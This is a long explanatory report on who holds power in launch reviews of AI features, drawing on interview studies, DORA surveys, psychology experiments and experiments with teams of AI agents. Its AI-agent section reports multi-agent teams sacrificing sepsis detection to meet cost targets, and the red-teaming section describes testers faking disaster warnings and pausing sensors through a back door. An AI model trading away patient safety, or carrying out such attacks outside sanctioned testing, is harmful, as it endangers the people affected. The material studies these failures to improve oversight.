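American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that during the SolarWinds case, industry leaders feared the SEC would "weaponize" honest risk assessments and discourage security chiefs from documenting flaws. *SEC Dismisses Remaining SolarWinds Claims* (2025), from the law firm Jones Day, says the suit "alarmed in-house gatekeepers". Both are evidence of fear, some of it from people who wanted the case to fail. No one seems to have published a comparison of what security staff wrote before and after October 2023. Such a study would be hard to do because a company that had moved its arguments to phone calls would have few written records and would not want to share them.

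Other cases give people a reason to write more. The ICO objected to Snap's one-word ratings, and Snap satisfied the regulator by explaining them. In 2022 a US jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a breach, so keeping a problem out of the record can be much more dangerous than recording it.

A company can also keep some of its risk analysis outside its formal assessments. Snap told the ICO that its detailed privacy and risk analysis was in separate internal documents, which the formal assessments only linked to. This may be innocent, since engineers rarely work in legal forms, but a regulator who reads only the required assessment could miss the actual argument.

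The effect of liability probably depends on who bears it. If the manager who signs a risk acceptance is liable, the reviewer has good reason to describe the flaw clearly, and the manager has a reason to fix it before signing. If the security chief is liable for whatever the department knew, each written finding adds to the case against the chief, who may start asking staff to report flaws by phone instead.

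The reviewer of the email assistant could reduce the legal risk by writing carefully, since a memo calling the feature "a disaster waiting to happen" would look terrible in court. A memo that estimates the leaks and proposes a fix would help the company's defence if the company followed the advice, but would do just as much harm as the first memo if the company ignored it.

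## What interviews with product managers and testers show

Most launch disputes never reach a court or a newspaper. Researchers have learned about some of them by interviewing product managers, testers, engineers and ethics staff under a promise of anonymity. The interviews are good evidence of how people see their own power at work, but people in different jobs disagree about who makes the decisions.

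### Product managers who say they don't decide

In earlier interviews, ethics staff and engineers described product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a feature ships and whether anyone gets time to examine its risks. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers themselves about this role.

The researchers interviewed 25 people in the United States, most of them at technology companies and about a quarter at director level. A large Californian technology company invited its employees and partners to take part and assured them that it would not see their answers. The researchers found others by email and through referrals. Each interview lasted 45 minutes to an hour, and the researchers sorted the transcripts into recurring themes. They also surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs. Google funded the study.

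Smith and colleagues concluded that product managers are more realistically described as "guardrails" than "gatekeepers", because they uphold standards that senior leaders have set and have little independent authority over ethical questions. The managers relied on other teams to bring problems to them and often left the decision to someone more senior. At larger companies, some assumed that a specialist team had already dealt with the risks. One manager said that so many teams looked at a product before release that he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

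A feature can launch without anybody having decided that its risks are acceptable. The engineers may expect the product manager to decide, while the product manager expects a vice president to decide, and the vice president sees a launch that nobody has objected to.

The product managers gave other reasons for not acting. Many weren't sure what responsible use of AI required, and one said that colleagues didn't know what to test or why. This manager added that promotions depended on shipping products, so stopping a launch without telling the team how to move forward would be a disaster. A reviewer who states a condition for approval provides at least some of that guidance.

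Interviewees said they would be more likely to act if leaders showed they cared about these risks, set clear policies and rewarded people for following them. One wanted managers to tell employees how the company would measure them on it, because their existing targets were all about growth and speed. Another said that when leaders send a clear message, everyone else feels free to mention what worries them.

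Smith and colleagues separate what a product manager can do alone from what needs the company's support. Without slowing the release, a manager can keep private data out of a model or ask how its developers trained it. Audits, red teaming and delays cost much more and need approval from more senior staff. Some companies had made the cheaper checks routine. At one, product managers recorded where their data came from and which licences covered it. The product's file then included an approval number that security or compliance staff could look up.

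The guardrail description is plausible, but it relies on what product managers say about themselves. Anyone asked about their responsibility for harm has a reason to assign it to others, and the researchers didn't watch the managers at work. The study was also open to people who only used AI tools in their jobs, so some participants may never have had to decide whether to release an AI feature.

The two descriptions can also both be true. A product manager may have no power to change the release date but still control whether a reviewer gets two days of an engineer's time. Under GitLab's procedure, a product group can stop a bug from blocking a release by moving it down a list, and the person who moves it is acting as a gatekeeper even if they feel they are only following the process.

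### Red teamers whose findings came too late

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or did closely related work. They recruited through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked the first participants to suggest others. They used two early interviews to refine the questions, and the remaining 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers coded the transcripts for themes. The interviewees' average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Five were university researchers, who had less to say about product launches.

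The study describes three obstacles inside organisations, which it calls resistance, inertia and mediocracy.

Resistance means that an organisation refuses to make the changes a test calls for. Eleven interviewees said red teaming started after engineers had built the software, so a serious finding could mean expensive rebuilding. One of them had tested a weather prediction system. His team first generated fake disaster warnings, which leaders liked enough to consider using for promotion. Then the testers got in through a back door and paused the sensors linked to the AI. The defenders could not fix the flaw because it lay in the system's basic design, and the leaders angrily ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win.

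Inertia keeps testers from looking in new places. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to search for flaws in that training, where the defenders expect them to look. A manager told another tester not to bother with attacks already described online, because the engineers would have fixed them. A red team could easily have checked that assumption. Outside experts can have blind spots too. Psychologists advised one team on a therapy chatbot, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when the chatbot sent them standard psychological questionnaires.

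In the study, "mediocracy" means doing only enough to avoid punishment. An engineer at an online shopping company said regulators were unlikely to single it out when safety violations were common. The company wouldn't be the least compliant, she said, but "we'll aim to be the second least". On a government project, a tester received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any. A chatbot that repeated none of them could still leak a user's email or encourage someone's delusions.

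The testers also tended to be junior to the people whose work they criticised. On one project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Even if interns had a formal veto, they might be reluctant to use it against people they hope will hire them.

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development. Early tests find problems before a company has spent heavily on a design, and testers seem less disruptive when everyone still expects the plan to change.

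This is a sensible argument, but the study doesn't compare projects that tested early with projects that tested late. Early testing can't replace a final check either, because some problems appear only when staff combine several changes, as with GPT-4o. The recommendation might also make inertia worse, since testers who work beside the developers for months will learn to think like them. Ren and colleagues suggest bringing in members of the public to supply fresh ideas. A company could also put one tester on the product team and keep another away from the project until a finished version is ready to attack.

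### When nobody clearly owns the outcome

Unclear responsibility led some of the product managers to assume that a feature was fine. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite effect in interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large multinational technology companies. The interviews lasted about an hour each. The researchers adjusted their recruitment and questions as themes emerged, then went back to 15 participants to check and refine their conclusions.

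Participants were comfortable with a language model when they could treat it as a tool that made suggestions while a person decided, but they became nervous when it seemed more like a teammate. One user-experience researcher said that then "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Teams responded by narrowing the model's task or adding reviews. If they still couldn't make its role clear, they often dropped the idea, even when they expected the model to perform well.

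The difference may come from whether people notice that responsibility is unclear. A designer who will personally have to defend the model's output notices at once, but a product manager who believes another team has approved the feature does not. If this explanation is right, a company could get more careful decisions by naming the person who will answer for a feature before the team builds it.

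Changing a model from a teammate to a tool often means reducing its permissions. An email assistant that only drafts messages leaves the user responsible for sending them. But a person can be formally in charge without exercising much control, like the testers in Anthropic's study who approved dangerous commands.

The interview guide included a question about how teams discussed concerns and disagreements, but Vishwarupe and colleagues report shared hesitation rather than arguments that one side won. They also don't say who made the final decision to drop a project. The study is much better evidence about why teams hesitate than about how they settle disputes.

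### The missing security reviewers

No recent interview study seems to focus on security staff who review AI features before launch. The closest studies are about AI in participants' own work. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), researchers asked staff who monitor their organisations for attacks how they might use language models. The interviewers presented five risks specific to these models because they expected that security experts might not know much about machine learning. Launch reviewers with the same background might need similar help, but the study didn't examine launch reviews.

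*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) covers developers who use AI coding assistants. Several said that pressure to ship code quickly discouraged the extra effort needed to use the tools securely. Testers and ethics staff complain about the same pressure, although these developers were writing software rather than reviewing other people's.

### What earlier interviewers heard

The older studies are mostly about staff who raised ethical concerns, such as bias or surveillance, but had no power to act on them. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. They found participants through referrals, spoke to most of them for 60 to 90 minutes, and grouped the answers into themes. All 26 did some work on responsible AI, a broad term for efforts to make AI fair, safe and accountable,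 and six worked in product management.

Eleven of the 26 interviewees volunteered to do this work outside their official jobs. One said that people responded to new concerns by asking, "Whose job is this?" Companies mostly acted when they feared bad publicity, so some staff asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

Most interviewees hoped that companies would one day require a responsible-AI review before releasing new features. Several groups at a separate workshop, held at a machine learning conference, went further and called for a veto that nobody could overrule. Participants had chosen to attend because the subject interested them, and they were discussing an imaginary company, so their proposal shows what advocates wanted but not whether such a veto would work.

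*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of product managers as gatekeepers. The lead author interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, for 30 to 70 minutes each. She found them through a list of professionals, referrals and LinkedIn. The researchers also spent about 40 hours observing talks and workshops.

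Product managers controlled the time and money that ethics staff needed. The managers were rarely hostile, but one former employee summed up their usual response as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when major changes were hardest. A participant with a background in philosophy thought that talking earlier would remove most of the anger, but wondered why teams kept coming so late.

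Company targets made the problem worse. An intern had to find evidence that leaving a platform unrestricted would cost the company more than slowing it down, but he never saw proof strong enough to persuade anyone. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on, and the intern had three bosses in three months. Another participant left a company partly because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches, with no protection if they resented it.

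Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director who disagreed. He had never consulted his company's fairness team and said that a small group couldn't keep auditing every product. He added that each team had its own standards and that the company already reviewed launches. He had a point about capacity, but he also said he had never noticed an ethical problem near a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

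For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied the ethical concerns of software engineers, including those outside AI and large technology companies. They advertised a survey on social media, on programming sites and at a developers' meetup, received 115 responses, and interviewed 21 of the respondents for an average of 41 minutes. They let participants decide what counted as an ethical concern, then sorted the answers into themes.

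Engineers had the most success when their concern matched what the company already wanted. When one engineer reported a possible error in safety software for cranes, colleagues investigated immediately, because several recent crane accidents had made everyone nervous. Another engineer objected to an app that would track employees everywhere, and proposed turning off the tracking when they left the work site. He said his manager agreed about the privacy problem but rejected the fix as "too much work."

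A few had more success by refusing. An engineer who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients told his manager to discipline or fire him, and the managers reconsidered. Others couldn't take that risk because they had families to support or would lose their visas if they lost their jobs. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers often recognised problems but lacked the power to resolve them. The study can't show how common such concerns are, but they don't seem rare. In a 2024 survey described in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), over half of 421 developers said they had regretted a project's social impact.

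### What has changed since

Launch pressure and late reviews appear in both the older and newer studies. In 2023, ethics staff complained that product teams consulted them after training a model, and two years later red teamers in China made a similar complaint about being consulted after engineers had built the software. Unclear responsibility is also a lasting problem. The question "Whose job is this?" from 2019 would fit easily into the recent interviews with product managers, who also repeat the complaint that companies reward people for shipping.

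Many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed were volunteers, while red teaming is now a paid job at some companies. A small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed already worked at companies that required an impact assessment and sent sensitive products to a committee. But a formal job doesn't guarantee influence, as in the case of the tester whose boss wanted the other side to win.

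### Where each group thinks the power lies

| Study | Who spoke | Where they thought power lay |
|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | Staff working on responsible AI | Senior staff, though often nobody was clearly responsible |
| Ali and colleagues | Mostly ethics staff | Product managers, and the leaders who set launch dates |
| Widder and colleagues | Software engineers | Managers and clients |
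| Smith and colleagues | Product managers | Senior leaders and specialist teams |
| Ren and colleagues | Mostly red teamers | Bosses, clients and the larger teams defending the product |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Designers and developers | Whoever was accountable for the outcome, if that was clear |

The studies agree that people who raise concerns need support from somebody senior, but differ on how much a product manager can do without it. Nearly every group said someone else made the final decision, which may mean that people near the top really do hold the power. But people also tend to notice limits on their own freedom more readily than limits on other people's, which alone could produce the same pattern. None of the studies focused on chief executives, who might have blamed investors or competitors.

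If product managers are gatekeepers, a company could improve its launches by training them or choosing more careful ones. If they are guardrails, those steps will achieve little until leaders change the rules and the rewards. A company could test which explanation is right by letting product managers delay any launch for two weeks without asking permission. If many used this power, a lack of authority had probably been holding them back. If hardly any did, the more likely obstacles would be their targets and bonuses, or a belief that the launches were safe.

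### How far to trust the interviews

Small samples are useful for finding out that something happens, but they give poor estimates of how often. If 10% of testers have been told to go easy on a product, a random sample of 17 testers has about a one in six chance of including none of them. If researchers found two such testers in a sample of that size, they couldn't tell whether the true rate was 3% or 30%.

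These samples weren't random either. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who refused cited confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. People may be least free to discuss the most serious disputes, and a product manager who regularly overrules reviewers has little reason to volunteer for a study of responsible AI. On the other hand, people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, and people recruited through referrals often share the views of whoever recommended them.

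A further problem is that Widder and colleagues relied mainly on what participants told them, rather than on messages written at the time. They acknowledge that participants may have described past events with hindsight, or in a way that made themselves look good. A manager may remember a vague complaint where an engineer remembers a firm warning.

The findings about ethics staff may also exaggerate how weak security reviewers are. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed envied their companies' formal checks for security and privacy. A security reviewer with a blocking finding has the backing of a formal check, which most of the interviewees lacked.

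None of these studies set out to interview both sides of the same dispute, which is their biggest gap. Ali and colleagues messaged ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. This suggests that product managers and responsible-AI teams may have little contact, but it isn't evidence about any particular dispute.

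Suppose the reviewer of the email assistant asks for two more weeks of testing, and the product manager refuses because a vice president has already said the date can't move. In separate interviews, the reviewer would describe a gatekeeper and the product manager would describe a guardrail. Both would be telling the truth, but a researcher would also need to ask the vice president whether anyone had ever mentioned the leaks.

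## Surveys and experiments on review structures

Interviews can show how a reviewer and a product manager each saw a dispute, but finding out whether a different kind of review would have led to a safer release takes a comparison. Surveys can compare organisations that already review releases in different ways, while experiments give similar groups different rules and compare the results. No one seems to have published either kind of comparison for launch reviews of AI features. The nearest evidence comes from studies of ordinary software, of people in laboratories, and of teams of AI agents.

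### Outside boards and slower releases

The best-known survey evidence comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google Cloud. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers. It asked how often their teams released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how many changes caused failures, and how quickly the teams recovered. It used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar cases, to sort the teams into four levels of performance.

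The lowest group made up 12% of teams. These "low performers" released software between once a month and once every six months, and roughly half their changes caused a problem that needed fixing. In the other three groups, typically no more than 15% of changes did.

DORA found that people in organisations that required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be on a low-performing team. If we assume, for illustration, that half of all teams had such a process, about 17% of those teams would be low performers, compared with 7% of the rest. DORA also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, although reducing failures is the main reason to require it.

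DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them together. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. If a team releases two changes a day, each day's release has a 2% chance of being bad, and engineers have two changes to check if that release goes wrong. If the team waits for a monthly board meeting and releases 40 changes at once, the chance of a bad release is 33%, and engineers have 40 changes to check. The number of faults is the same in both cases, but each one takes longer to find in the larger release.

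DORA recommends peer review instead. Another member of the team approves each change while the work is still going on, and automated tests catch common errors. This still prevents anyone from releasing code entirely alone, as many financial and government rules require. Teams that clearly understood how to get a change approved were also 1.8 times more likely to be in the top-performing group.

### Why the board may not be to blame

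A survey taken at one moment can't establish DORA's conclusion that adding heavier approvals makes things worse. DORA points out that organisations often create a board after a series of bad releases, so failures may lead to boards rather than the other way round. Company size may also explain the link, since large companies may have both more boards and older, more complex software, and DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse.

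The sample could also have biased the result. DORA advertised the survey online and asked people to pass it on, so it mostly reached people who already knew about DevOps, a movement that favours small, frequent releases. Respondents also rated their own teams, and someone annoyed by an approval board may remember the delays better than the faults it caught.

The bigger difficulty for AI features is that DORA counted a change as a failure only if it degraded the service and the team had to repair or withdraw it. That definition would include the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI rolled back, but not a leak that nobody notices. An outside board could therefore prevent many such leaks without improving the team's score.

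DORA recommends that boards stop inspecting individual changes, but says they can still help with business decisions that need senior approval, such as choosing between an earlier release and a lower risk. Most disputes over AI launches are about that choice. DORA's headline finding is a good reason not to send every change to a prompt through a committee, but it is little help in judging whether Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board was a good idea.

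### What AI has done to the comparison

More recent DORA surveys cover how AI tools affect software developers. They don't examine features that contain AI, but they matter to reviewers, who have to handle what those developers produce.

In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in the amount of software teams delivered and a 7.2% rise in instability, a measure of how often releases fail and need repair. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses from June and July 2025. In that survey, people who used AI more reported delivering more software, but their releases were still less stable.

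DORA found no sign that instability did less damage among heavy users of AI. It was testing the argument, made by some developers, that instability matters less when AI helps a team fix its mistakes quickly. Unstable releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout. As in 2019, these are correlations in self-reported data.

*The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), DORA's guide to calculating the return on AI tools, describes code piling up as it waits for manual security reviews. It argues that approval and testing have to grow with the volume of code. The peer review that DORA recommended in 2019 has the same problem, since a colleague can read only so much in a day. In the 2026 talk *AI is an Amplifier*, Nathen Harvey, DORA's lead, treated code reviews as one of the bottlenecks that companies need to get past.

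If a security reviewer can properly examine 10 changes a week and the product team starts producing 30, the company must hire more reviewers, automate some checks, examine each change less carefully, or let a queue build up. Meta chose to automate most of its risk reviews. If a company doesn't choose, a queue will probably build up and its product managers will blame the reviewer for the delay.

### How many organisations check AI tools

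The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of organisations have a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all organisations, 40% review their tools periodically and 24% do so only once. About a third have no process.

The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) used only 321 responses. For the later survey, the Forum received 873 responses from 99 countries in August to October 2025 and kept 804. In random samples of these sizes, chance could move the earlier figure by about 5 percentage points and the later one by about 3, far too little to explain a 27-point rise. But the samples weren't random, and a different mix of countries or employers could account for part of the rise.

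Another survey suggests that oversight still lags behind AI use. FM magazine's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* describes a 2026 SANS Institute survey in which the share of security and IT professionals actively using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, while governance matured more slowly. That survey covers AI that companies use to defend themselves, and the World Economic Forum likewise asked about the tools organisations deploy. A company could check every AI assistant its staff use and still lack a good review process for the assistants it sells.

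Neither figure measures whether the checks work. Months before its assessment satisfied the regulator, Snap could truthfully have reported in a survey that it had a process for My AI. A periodic review might mean a week of attacks by a skilled red team or copying last year's form.

It would be more useful to ask how many launches the review changed, how many it delayed, who could overrule it, and how many serious problems turned up later in features it had approved. The answers would still need careful interpretation, because a review that changes no launches may still lead product teams to fix problems before it starts.

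### How a lucky escape looks like success

Experiments can give better evidence about causes than surveys, because researchers decide who receives which information. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley ran experiments on near misses, in which only luck prevents a risky decision from causing serious harm.

In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and space industry workers, including NASA staff, to judge an imaginary manager called Chris. Under time pressure, Chris had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. Chris's decisions were the same in every version, but the ending varied. In one version, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the mission survived because of how the spacecraft happened to be facing the sun. In the third, the spacecraft faced the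 wrong way and was lost. People rated Chris about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the loss.

In another experiment, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive when there was a 95% chance of a severe storm. Driving through a storm carried a 40% risk of wrecking the wheels. Half the participants were told that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

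When the researchers asked, both groups still put the rover's risk of failure in each storm at 40%. A driver who learned that the rover had survived three storms might reasonably suspect a lower risk, since a rover with a 40% risk in each storm would survive three only 22% of the time. But the people who knew about the rover's escapes seem to have become more comfortable with the same risk, which is close to what Vaughan described in NASA's approvals before Challenger.

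A four-week trial of the email assistant with no leaks could have a similar effect. The product manager and the reviewer expected that outcome from the start, but Dillon and Tinsley's results suggest that both the vice president and the reviewer might still find it reassuring.

Participants in these experiments did not risk a real rover or their jobs, so the effect could be weaker among people who would have to answer for the damage. How an organisation describes a near miss also matters. In a 2012 study with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people took more precautions after a near miss that reminded them how close the harm had come. A company that catches a flaw just before an attacker uses it should therefore record how many mailboxes the attacker could have read, because writing only that no users were affected, even if accurate, encourages people to relax.

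### Real dissent and appointed devil's advocates

Companies sometimes try to improve a decision by asking someone to argue against it. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared groups in which one person really disagreed with groups in which a devil's advocate had been told to argue the other side. The study used three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about that person's own opinion. Real dissent led people to produce more and better ideas than any of the three.

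In a companion study published the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could even backfire. People who heard one tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held. They may have felt that they had considered the other side, when they had only practised arguing against it.

An appointed critic can still be useful. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged recommendation. An appointed critic is probably better than no critic, but worse than a person who believes the objection.

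It is less clear whether a security reviewer is more like a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate. The reviewer usually believes the finding, but colleagues may discount it because finding problems is the reviewer's job. They can do so more easily if the reviewer objects to everything. If the reviewer approves 18 of 20 launches without conditions, the product team learns much more from the two objections. OpenAI's model testers had an advantage because nobody had assigned them to dislike the GPT-4o update, but the company released it despite their concerns.

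These were short experiments in which people had little at stake and no history with each other. In a company, a sincere dissenter may also be penalized later, as Burris's study of performance ratings suggests. Nemeth's results are a reason to protect people who already disagree, rather than to appoint someone to disagree on their behalf.

### A safety lead for a team of AI agents

Researchers can rerun a team of AI agents dozens of times with one rule changed, which they can't do with a company. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same tasks, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. One agent in each team was a project manager that split the work among eight programmers. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model on the software tasks.

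In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatments, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100, or $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

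Teams usually sacrificed more safety than a single agent did, and using a more capable model didn't reliably make a team safer. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

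The researchers then tried several structures that resemble those in companies:

- A separate reviewer for each programmer did not reliably close the gap.
- Programmers reviewing each other's work, or the project manager reviewing all of it, did no better. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't make any of these arrangements reliable.
- Making every programmer responsible for safety was unreliable, and so was requiring them to escalate concerns to the project manager.
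- Naming one programmer as safety lead, with power to change any file, often helped but was uneven across models.
- The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the work, setting out what safety required of the whole system.

Across the five models in the sepsis task, the safety lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. The document alone raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32.

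Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. An AI model read the agents' records and noted whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but much less in the news task.

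In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone over an intercom who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. The product manager who was "just trusting my colleagues" to have approved a feature had the same reason to leave the matter to others.

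The result about safety leads has two limitations. The lead had both a clear responsibility and the power to repair anything, so the experiment can't show how well a lead would do with the title alone. A security reviewer who can only write up findings has less power. The researchers also treated the single agent's balance between cost and safety as the right one. Since no program could meet both goals, the lead improved safety by spending more money. A product manager could fairly object that appointing someone to care about safety will always move the decision toward safety, which doesn't prove the new balance is better.

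### Limiting when a reviewer can overrule

In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Fuad Ali (2026) tested taking away some of a reviewer's power to intervene, whereas a safety lead gains that power.

In Ali's experiments, one AI agent proposed an option from a list of seven and another reviewed the proposal. The chosen option first had to satisfy a fixed rule that protected one party, and then serve everyone as well as possible. Ali took each review and worked out the result under two arrangements:

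1. Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the proposal.
2. Under the evidence rule, it replaced the proposal only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke the fixed rule and that the replacement did not.

In the simplest test, only one option satisfied the fixed rule. A small model, Qwen3-8B, reviewed 192 proposals, half of them correct. It reached the right answer in 180 cases with broad authority and in 186 under the evidence rule. The evidence rule kept it from spoiling 8 correct proposals but also blocked 2 valid corrections. The net gain was 6 cases, or about 3 percentage points, with a statistical range from zero to about 6 points.

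In a launch review, spoiling a correct proposal is like blocking a safe feature, and failing to correct a bad one is like passing a dangerous feature. Any rule that makes it harder for reviewers to intervene will tend to reduce the first error and increase the second. The evidence rule prevented 8 errors of the first kind and added 2 of the second, so it reduced the total number of errors but made things worse overall if passing a dangerous feature does more than four times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

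The balance also depends on how many proposals are bad. Suppose only 5% of 1,000 launches are dangerous and the error rates stay the same. The evidence rule would then prevent about 79 wrongful blocks and let through about one extra dangerous launch. A company should prefer broad authority only if that launch would do more harm than 79 needless delays, as it might if the feature were an assistant that can forward a million people's bank statements.

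The evidence rule's benefit and drawback were both larger in harder tests. When several options satisfied the fixed rule, reviewers with broad authority replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones, and the evidence rule prevented all of these mistakes. But in a task about choosing public projects, many proposals were allowed but were not the best available. The evidence rule stopped reviewers from improving them, which lowered performance by 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other.

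Ali also let the two reviewer models, Qwen and Mistral, keep a proposal, replace it or escalate. Qwen kept every correct proposal, but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the fixed rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals. Neither model escalated in 288 reviews.

Ali warns that the study tested no people, and the numbers may not apply to people for other reasons too. Both models were small, and much more capable ones now exist. Each task had a known right answer, and a computer could check the reviewer's evidence, whereas people in a launch dispute often disagree about the evidence itself. People would also adapt. A reviewer who can intervene only by citing a broken rule will learn to find one for every objection, or will stop raising problems that the rules don't mention. Neither Boisjoly nor the testers who thought GPT-4o felt off could have met Ali's standard.

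### Comparing the structures

An agreed threshold is a milder version of the evidence rule, since both sides settle in advance what will stop a release. Google's error budgets show that a large company can use such a threshold, but Google hasn't published a trial comparing them with another method. A threshold also has to settle whether a release goes ahead. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a study of people who wrote standing rules for an AI agent. For most rules, they chose to have the agent ask them each time, and when it asked, they often approved actions that went beyond their original request. A launch rule that says "discuss any serious finding" has the same weakness, because it postpones the argument until the launch date is close.

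A company could compare review structures by randomly assigning its launches to them, but harmful launches may be too rare for this to work. If 5% of launches cause serious harm and a better structure halves that, the company would need about 900 launches under each structure to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Planting known flaws would be much quicker. Engineers could hide a realistic flaw in a test copy of each feature, then count how many the reviewers find and how many the company fixes. If one structure dealt with 50% of the flaws and another with 75%, about 55 features under each would probably be enough to detect the difference. This would test the review itself, but not how a company weighs a real launch date against a real flaw, since everyone would know that some of the flaws were planted. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for AI features, so the evidence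 for each structure is still mostly indirect.

| Structure | Main evidence | Strength for AI launches |
|---|---|---|
| Outside board | DORA found more low-performing teams and no sign of fewer failed changes | Moderate against boards for routine changes; very weak on whether they should decide about serious risks |
| Peer review | DORA favours it for ordinary software, but it was unreliable in the AI teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested | Weak and mixed |
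| Embedded reviewer | Red teamers in interviews wanted to start earlier; reviewers paired with AI programmers did not reliably help | Very weak; no comparison with separate reviewers |
| Agreed threshold | Google uses error budgets; Ali found that a strict evidence rule prevents some errors and causes others | Weak; no trial on real launches |
| Named risk owner | A safety lead with power to make repairs often helped AI teams; experiments on people support the idea that shared responsibility weakens action | Moderate for the cause, weak for its effect in companies |
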